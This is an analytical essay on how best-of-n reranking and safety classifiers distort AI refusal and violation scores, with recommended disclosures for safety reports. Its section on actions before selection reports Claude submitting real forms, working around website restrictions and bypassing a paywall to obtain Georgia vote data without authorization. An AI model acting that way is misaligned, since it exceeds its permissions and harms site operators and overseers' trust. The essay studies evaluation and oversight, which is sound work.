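SecureBio could run a paired test because OpenAI supplied variants with the classifiers off. Testers who use the ordinary developer interface often can't separate the classifiers' effects from the model's own behaviour. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine research tasks and on tasks that conceal a biological hazard. The developers' interfaces rejected so many requests that they left few of the models' own decisions to study.

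When LatchBio let the agents reason about the tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazardous ones, compared with 13 percent when it did not. LatchBio calls these estimates preliminary because the sample was small.

The requests that get past a filter are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests and the policy refuses 5 of the 20 that reach it. The policy's measured refusal rate is 25 percent, but its rate on all 100 could be anything from 5 to 85 percent, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the other 80.

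In a later analysis of Grok 4.6, LatchBio attributed the model's refusals mainly to its own intelligence rather than to input classifiers. Grok 4.6 was the only model LatchBio tested that, with every kind of agent software, refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. Its refusal score is much better evidence of the model's own behaviour than a similar score from a heavily filtered interface would be.

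A system-level score can also change while the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent because Google had introduced refusals at the interface. Its answers to the harmless prompts were unaffected, so this was a real improvement for the public, but someone comparing the two scores could easily have attributed it to a change in the model.

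GPT-5.5 Pro, a mode that combines parallel attempts, got worse at refusing the dangerous prompts over the same period. An outside tester can't tell whether OpenAI changed the filters, the model or the way the mode combines its attempts.

Developers' own comparisons can leave the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models would plan and run a political influence campaign without human prompting. With "safeguards and training in place", the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and the comparison does that well. Measuring how much of the refusing came from training would require a version with its trained refusals intact and the external safeguards off, like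 SecureBio's.

### The dispute over voting information

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search features. Testers asked questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports results for an October sample in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled someone, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were inaccurate or outdated, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

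NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported the dispute that followed. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because some of its election safeguards are part of Claude.ai rather than the model. According to Anthropic, every conversation on Claude.ai includes instructions on political neutrality, and questions about voter registration or polling places bring up a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Someone who sends the same question through the developer interface doesn't see the banner.

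Both sides could be right. The banner appears beside the answer and doesn't correct it, so a grader who reads only the text would count a wrong deadline as an error on either interface. A voter who followed the link could still find the right date. A heading in Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) credits the company's safeguards with pointing people to reliable sources, which is separate from whether Claude's own answers were correct.

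The weight to give the web comparison depends on how many answers it covered. By the formula used earlier for comparing two modes, testers would need about 170 answers from each interface for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from one in three to one in five. With a few dozen answers, they could call the interfaces "comparable" and miss a substantial improvement.

This is much weaker evidence of a hidden flaw than the Astra test. If the nonprofit is right, the website's safeguards did little to improve the answers, so they weren't hiding much. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, with web search on in both, would largely settle whether the nonprofit is right.

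During the 2024 election campaign, an article in the Las Vegas Sun described a test in which about 50 experts questioned five leading models through their developer interfaces and rated half of the responses inaccurate. The testers acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but defended the choice because other services are built on them. That reason still applies, since a county that builds a voting assistant on the developer interface needs to know the error rate there, even if Claude.ai has a lower one.

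### When people get the policy without the selector

A developer interface is one of several places where a selector may be missing:

| Situation | Why the selector may be missing |
|---|---|
| Open weights | The person running the model decides what other software to use |
| Developer access | The developer may apply selection only in its own app |
| Trusted access | The developer relaxes safeguards for vetted customers |
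| Outage | The selector fails and the product shows an unranked draft |
| Cost-saving | The developer generates fewer drafts, or only one |

When a model's weights are open, its own refusals may be the only ones left, so the Artificial Analysis index tests open models without classifiers. Even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions in the BioTIER prompts. SecureBio estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability.

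Developers can also protect their own apps and their programming interfaces differently. An older Anthropic page on election misuse lists changes to prompts for claude.ai and audits of customer use for the programming interface. An audit can lead to a suspended account, but it doesn't improve an answer the customer has already received.

Trusted access is harder to avoid because some people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. BioTIER includes 149 prompts that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A selector that always preferred refusals would make such a program useless, so the developer would have to replace the selector or turn it off. SecureBio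 says the model's own refusals matter even when the classifiers work, both because of trusted access and because attackers may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak.

Outages and shortages of computing power are more speculative, but they follow from how reranking works. A product can refuse to answer while its filter is down, but when a reranker stops responding, the product already has sixteen finished drafts, and showing the first may seem better than showing nothing. A developer short of computing power could also cut n from 16 to 1 at busy times, and users would notice only that answers came faster.

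Even a short absence can matter. Suppose a policy violates the standard in 5 percent of single answers and 0.1 percent of reranked ones, and the selector is missing for 2 percent of requests. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 5\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.2\%,$$

or twice the reported figure. Half of all violations would come from the 2 percent of requests without a selector.

### Actions that happen before selection

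Selecting the best of several outputs works for text because a draft does nothing until someone reads it. But an agent can send messages, fill in forms or buy things before it finishes its answer. If a product runs several agents on a live service and then keeps the best run, the other agents' actions have already happened.

Two recent reports about Claude illustrate such actions, though neither involves reranking. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during testing and internal use. Later in October 2026, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had obtained the data on its own initiative.

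The harm in Georgia appears to have been small. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, explains that Claude requested a token, a digital pass, to query a dashboard whose data normally costs money. It obtained total vote counts and didn't read or change any registration records. Compton (2026), in *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*, reports that Georgia officials described the data as publicly available. But if this had been one of sixteen runs, discarding it afterward wouldn't have undone the request or the paywall bypass.

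Reranking can make this kind of harm more likely while improving the score. Suppose each run has an independent 1 percent chance of taking an unauthorized action. With 16 runs, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%.$$

A perfect selector would almost never choose a run that had misbehaved, so an evaluator who graded only the chosen runs would report a violation rate close to zero. Website operators would still experience the 15 percent violation rate across all runs. An evaluation of such a product therefore has to count actions in every run, including the discarded ones.

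Well-behaved agents can also cause problems. If a user asks for a restaurant table and all sixteen agents book one, the selector can choose the best confirmation message, but someone still has to cancel the other fifteen bookings.

A developer can avoid much of this by moving selection earlier. The policy could propose several next actions, and the selector could choose one before the agent carries it out. Alternatively, all the agents could work in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the service, and only the chosen run's actions would go to the real service. Sandboxes are hard to build for websites the developer doesn't control. Letting agents read live sites but not change them is simpler, but it might not have prevented the Georgia incident, where the unauthorized action was obtaining data. After the earlier incidents, Anthropic took the stricter step of cutting off live web access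 for its internal evaluations.

### The case for layered defense

A developer can reply that the policy was always meant to be one of several protections. OpenAI describes its defense against cyber abuse as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of threats. xAI also says it builds Grok's safeguards in layers. On this view, a flawed policy behind a good filter is an acceptable design, and critics who look at the policy alone are judging only part of the system.

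This is a good argument, and the Astra test partly supports it. The early variant almost never refused on its own, yet every version with production safeguards refused every request in the test. No layer has to be perfect. If a filter misses 2 percent of harmful requests and the policy complies with 5 percent, only 0.1 percent get past both, provided the failures are independent.

The argument does require the developer to measure each layer. Before SecureBio's interim report, anyone who assumed that GPT-6.2 Astra refused as reliably as its predecessors would have counted two strong barriers on this test when there was only one. It is therefore useful that OpenAI runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards, but the surrounding software also needs separate tests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that Mistral released a safety classifier,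 Shieldstral, without disclosing its performance on major biosecurity tasks. LatchBio then adapted its benchmark to test such classifiers separately.

The layers must also fail on different requests. In the example above, suppose the policy complies with half of the requests that the filter misses, because the same disguise works on both. Then 1 percent of requests get past both layers, ten times as many as before, although the separate failure rates are still 2 and 5 percent. Testing each layer on its own wouldn't reveal this, so the developer has to test one layer on the requests that the other missed.

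Generation and reranking are especially likely to fail together when the policy picks among its own drafts, because if it misreads a disguised request while writing, it may misread it again while choosing.

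## What a safety report should disclose about selection

Testing the policy and the selector separately helps outsiders only if the developer publishes both results. None of the main rules for AI safety reports clearly requires developers to do so. Those that come closest are a European code of practice, two US state laws and three voluntary standards for evaluations.

| Rule | Who follows it | Could a developer comply while publishing only a reranked score? |
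|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Yes in public, but probably not in the confidential report to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Yes, unless the score makes a claim about catastrophic risk misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | Probably, unless the state adds rules |
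| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators | Yes, because it covers the evaluator's report and not the developer's |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Anyone who chooses to | Yes, because it is voluntary |
| STREAM, version 1 | Anyone who chooses to | Yes, because it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks |

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers "systemic risks", large-scale risks from the most capable models. Developers must always assess four of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

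The code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

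Appendix 3.2 is the passage most relevant to reranking. It covers elicitation, which means bringing out the full range of what a model can do or tends to do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". Their elicitation must be at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model, and it must "match the expected use context".

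When a product reranks its outputs, its expected use includes the selector, but someone who steals the weights would run the model without it. A duty to cover both expected use and weight theft therefore comes close to requiring two scores, one with selection and one without.

Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". A developer that supplied only reranked results would leave out half of that comparison.

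The code lists output filters as an example of a safety mitigation, so a selector that picks the safest draft would probably count as one too. A selector that picks the most helpful draft might not, so a developer could treat it as an ordinary part of the product and leave it on for both halves of the comparison. The AI Office could still find out about it, because signatories must be ready to explain on request how a product's "software components build or feed into each other".

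The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code doesn't specify whether discarded drafts count as outputs. Even if they do, a sample of five drafts from a policy that fails 5 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of including a failure. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and for a reranked product it should also ask for the discarded drafts.

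The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results, so signatories could include only a reranked score. Ordinary over-refusal and mild sycophancy may fall outside the chapter, since they aren't obviously systemic risks.

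### Why a rule for capabilities can flatter an alignment score

Most guidance on elicitation is about finding the most dangerous thing a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the goal as testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

Developers already report some tests this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2. Its examples of extra test-time compute include flexible token limits in hacking tests and "pass@5" results in weapons tests. Under pass@5, a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds.

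Giving a model five attempts instead of one can make it look more dangerous on a capability test and safer on an alignment test. Suppose a model has an independent 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the same chance of giving a harmful answer each time it responds to a request. Pass@5 raises the capability score to 41 percent, while a perfect selector that picks the safest of five answers lowers the violation rate to 0.001 percent. A rule that only requires developers to use plenty of compute therefore makes it harder for a model to appear safe on the capability test and easier on the alignment test.

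The European code avoids part of this problem because it applies elicitation to propensities (a model's tendencies) as well as capabilities. Its glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" either one so that evaluators can measure its full range. For a harmful tendency, a sensible reading is that the tester should switch off a selector that hides it, or count a failure if any of the five answers is harmful. The second method would also give a violation rate of 41 percent. The code doesn't state this explicitly, and adding a line that does would remove the ambiguity.

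### State laws and voluntary standards

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

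Those duties don't require a developer to describe a selector. The law's ban on false statements offers some protection. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) includes the same ban in its analysis of an earlier draft. If a developer cited a reranked score as proof that its weights posed little catastrophic risk, the claim might be misleading enough to break the law. A reranked score for everyday honesty or politeness would be much harder to challenge.

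New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it into line with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists a model's release date, supported languages and output modalities among the required disclosures. None of these would reveal how a product picks its answers. The amended law also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, which it could perhaps use to require more disclosure.

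AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is a standard for outside evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, applies it by disclosing the model configurations, agent scaffolds, tools and other settings behind each result. SecureBio also requests versions of the model without safety filters or safety fine-tuning.

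Readers would learn most of what they need if developers reported their own scores this way. But an evaluator can disclose a selector only if it knows the selector exists. If the developer's interface generates eight drafts and returns only one, an evaluator could follow the standard carefully and still publish a reranked score as though the model had answered once. Evaluators should ask developers how many drafts the interface generates and what selects the one it returns.

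The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the first public draft until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practice for automated evaluations in July 2026. The document excludes refusal testing, even when it is automated, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions leave a more specific gap for reranking, because refusal rates are among the alignment scores that selection can change most, and the main difficulty with a reranked score is interpreting it.

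STREAM is a checklist for reporting evaluations, and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Its main advantage is that outsiders can apply it without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) used it to compare published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders could use a similar checklist for selection to mark which items a developer left out.

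### A minimum record

A disclosure checklist for selection needs about eight items. The most important are the single-sample score and the reranked score, measured on the same prompts with the same judge. The reranked score should use the same number of candidates per response (n) as the deployed product. Policies whose single samples fail at very different rates can have the same reranked score, so the reranked score can't replace the single-sample score.

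A safety report should also give the share of prompts on which every draft failed. No selector could have picked a good answer for those prompts, so this share helps distinguish the policy's failures from the selector's mistakes. The distinction is less clear if the product merges drafts instead of picking one. The report should also give the over-refusal rate alongside the violation rate, with and without selection.

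The developer should describe the selector in a sentence and state whether it shares training data or a base model with the judge. The LARA experiment suggested that selection may appear more beneficial than it is when the judge and selector are related. The developer should also report the tokens used or money spent per answer.

The developer should also state how many attempts the test allows each user and in which settings selection is off. For agents, the developer should also report the unauthorized actions from every run, including discarded runs.

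The OpenAI, Google and xAI safety reports described earlier already contain parts of this record. A useful label can be short. SecureBio, for example, calls its biology knowledge results "refusal-corrected" and explains in two sentences that they exclude refused questions and so don't describe the help ordinary users would get.

### The record for an invented model

The model Heron and all its figures are invented. Heron's chat app uses best-of-8. The developer tested it on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

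| Item | One answer, no selector | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, one user attempt | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful prompts with a violation within ten attempts | 10.4% | 5.7% |
| Harmful prompts on which all eight drafts failed | Not applicable | 0.5% |
| Over-refusal | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Cost per answer | 0.6 cents | 5.4 cents |
| Selector | None | Reward model trained on the developer's safety labels |
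| Judge | Separate model, trained partly on the same labels | The same judge |
| Where customers get it | Developer interface, and the app at busy times (30% of requests) | The app at other times (70% of requests) |

A press release would probably say that Heron has a violation rate of 1.2 percent. That is accurate for someone who uses the app at a quiet time and asks once. A company building its own product on the developer interface should expect 4.5 percent on similar prompts. If harmful requests are equally common in both settings, the rate across all of them is

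$$0.3 \times 4.5\% + 0.7 \times 1.2\% \approx 2.2\%.$$

Heron's selector lowered the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points, from 4.5 to 1.2 percent. A perfect selector could have lowered it to 0.5 percent, so Heron's achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement. A better selector could remove up to 0.7 points more. To get below 0.5 percent, the developer would need to train the policy further or generate more varied drafts.

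The selector doesn't offer much protection against persistent users. A user who tries a harmful prompt ten times with the selector on has a 5.7 percent chance of getting a violation, compared with 4.5 percent for a user who tries once with it off.

The over-refusal row may change some readers' minds about whether the selector is worthwhile. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 requests are harmful and the test prompts are typical of real ones. Using the selector on every request would result in 33 fewer harmful answers and 4,455 more refusals of harmless requests, or 135 extra refusals for every violation prevented. That could be a good trade if the violations are instructions for making a weapon, but a poor one if they are rude jokes. The real number of refusals would probably be lower, because test prompts are often harder than ordinary requests. Readers who see only the violation rate wouldn't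 know to ask about these refusals.

The shared labels are a reason to treat the 1.2 percent as optimistic. The developer could check this by having people grade a few hundred of the chosen answers and a few hundred random drafts.

The record also helps readers compare systems. Suppose a rival reports a violation rate of 2 percent from single answers on the same test. The rival's policy fails less than half as often as Heron's, although Heron has the lower headline rate because it uses a selector. The rival could still add one. Someone choosing a chat app might reasonably pick Heron, but someone choosing a model to build on should probably pick the rival.

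### Trade secrets

Developers may not want competitors to know how many drafts they generate or what their selectors reward. This is a fair reason to keep those details private, but not to withhold the single-sample score, since competitors can't learn anything about the selector from it. If a developer is willing to add only one number to its report, it should add the single-sample score.

A developer can report some of the other items as ranges to keep the exact values private. A customer who reads "between 5 and 16 drafts" learns roughly what kind of system it is, but not the exact setting. A range can't replace the single-sample score, because a given reranked score could come from a much weaker policy with 16 drafts than with 5. Cost per answer can also reveal the setting. A competitor who saw that Heron's two settings cost 0.6 and 5.4 cents per answer would guess that the app generates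 eight or nine drafts, so Heron's developer might prefer to publish that cost as a range too.

A developer can give the exact details to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. Under the European code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without commercial redactions and must treat it as confidential. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Companies routinely show auditors financial records that competitors never see, and a selector seems no harder to protect.

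Confidential review works only if the reviewer can report bad news. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before it publishes a report, but developers can't remove unfavorable results. SecureBio also states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access.

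Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, doubts that these protections go far enough. He argues that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. His criticism is a good reason to publish the main scores, which anyone can question, and to use confidential review only for details such as the selector's design.

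### Help to attackers

A full record could also help people who want harmful answers. If Heron's developer announces that selection is off in the developer interface, attackers will know to use that interface. They could probably discover this by sending the same prompts to both services, but the announcement would save them some work.

Publishing most of the record carries little risk, because a violation rate doesn't reveal which prompts cause violations. More specific details are sensitive, such as the ten prompts on which all of Heron's drafts failed, or the hours when the app stops reranking. The developer can publish the share of requests answered without selection and keep the schedule private.

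In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes making high-level findings and study limitations public, sharing in-depth methods within trusted networks, and keeping specific vulnerabilities private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favors "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about methods and metrics but may withhold details that would help with misuse. Under either approach, all the percentages in Heron's record could be public.

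### The cost of testing twice

The European code recognizes that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate", and reporting a single-sample score for a best-of-n product does not require running every safety test twice. As explained earlier, the product already generates the drafts needed for that score, so the only extra work is grading them.

Finding the prompts on which every draft failed is also cheaper than it looks. If the chosen answer is safe, then at least one draft was safe, and the judge can skip the rest. Heron's chosen answers failed on 24 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, so the judge had to read the other seven drafts only for those 24. The total for the harmful prompts is at most

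$$2 \times 2{,}000 + 7 \times 24 = 4{,}168$$

grades, compared with 16,000 for grading every draft.

Repeated attempts cost more because the product has to generate new drafts each time. At Heron's price, nine more attempts at each harmful prompt would cost about $970, which is trivial for a large developer. The cost would be much higher for agents that work for hours on each task, so a developer could test a random sample of tasks and publish the margin of error. Readers would still learn more from that estimate than from a blank row.

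### Products that keep changing

A report on best-of-8 goes out of date as soon as the app switches to best-of-4. The single-sample score stays valid until the weights or the test conditions change. For best-of-n scores, the developer can test several values of n in advance. If Heron's record covered 1, 4, 8 and 16 drafts, the developer could switch among them without running new tests, as long as it kept the same selector.

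The European code requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reason to think that a change has seriously weakened their case that the risks are acceptable, and it gives an "increase in inference compute" as an example. A reduction can matter just as much for a product whose safety depends on selection. If Heron's developer cut the app from eight drafts to one to save money, the violation rate would rise from 1.2 to 4.5 percent without any change to the model. The developer should update the record before making that change.
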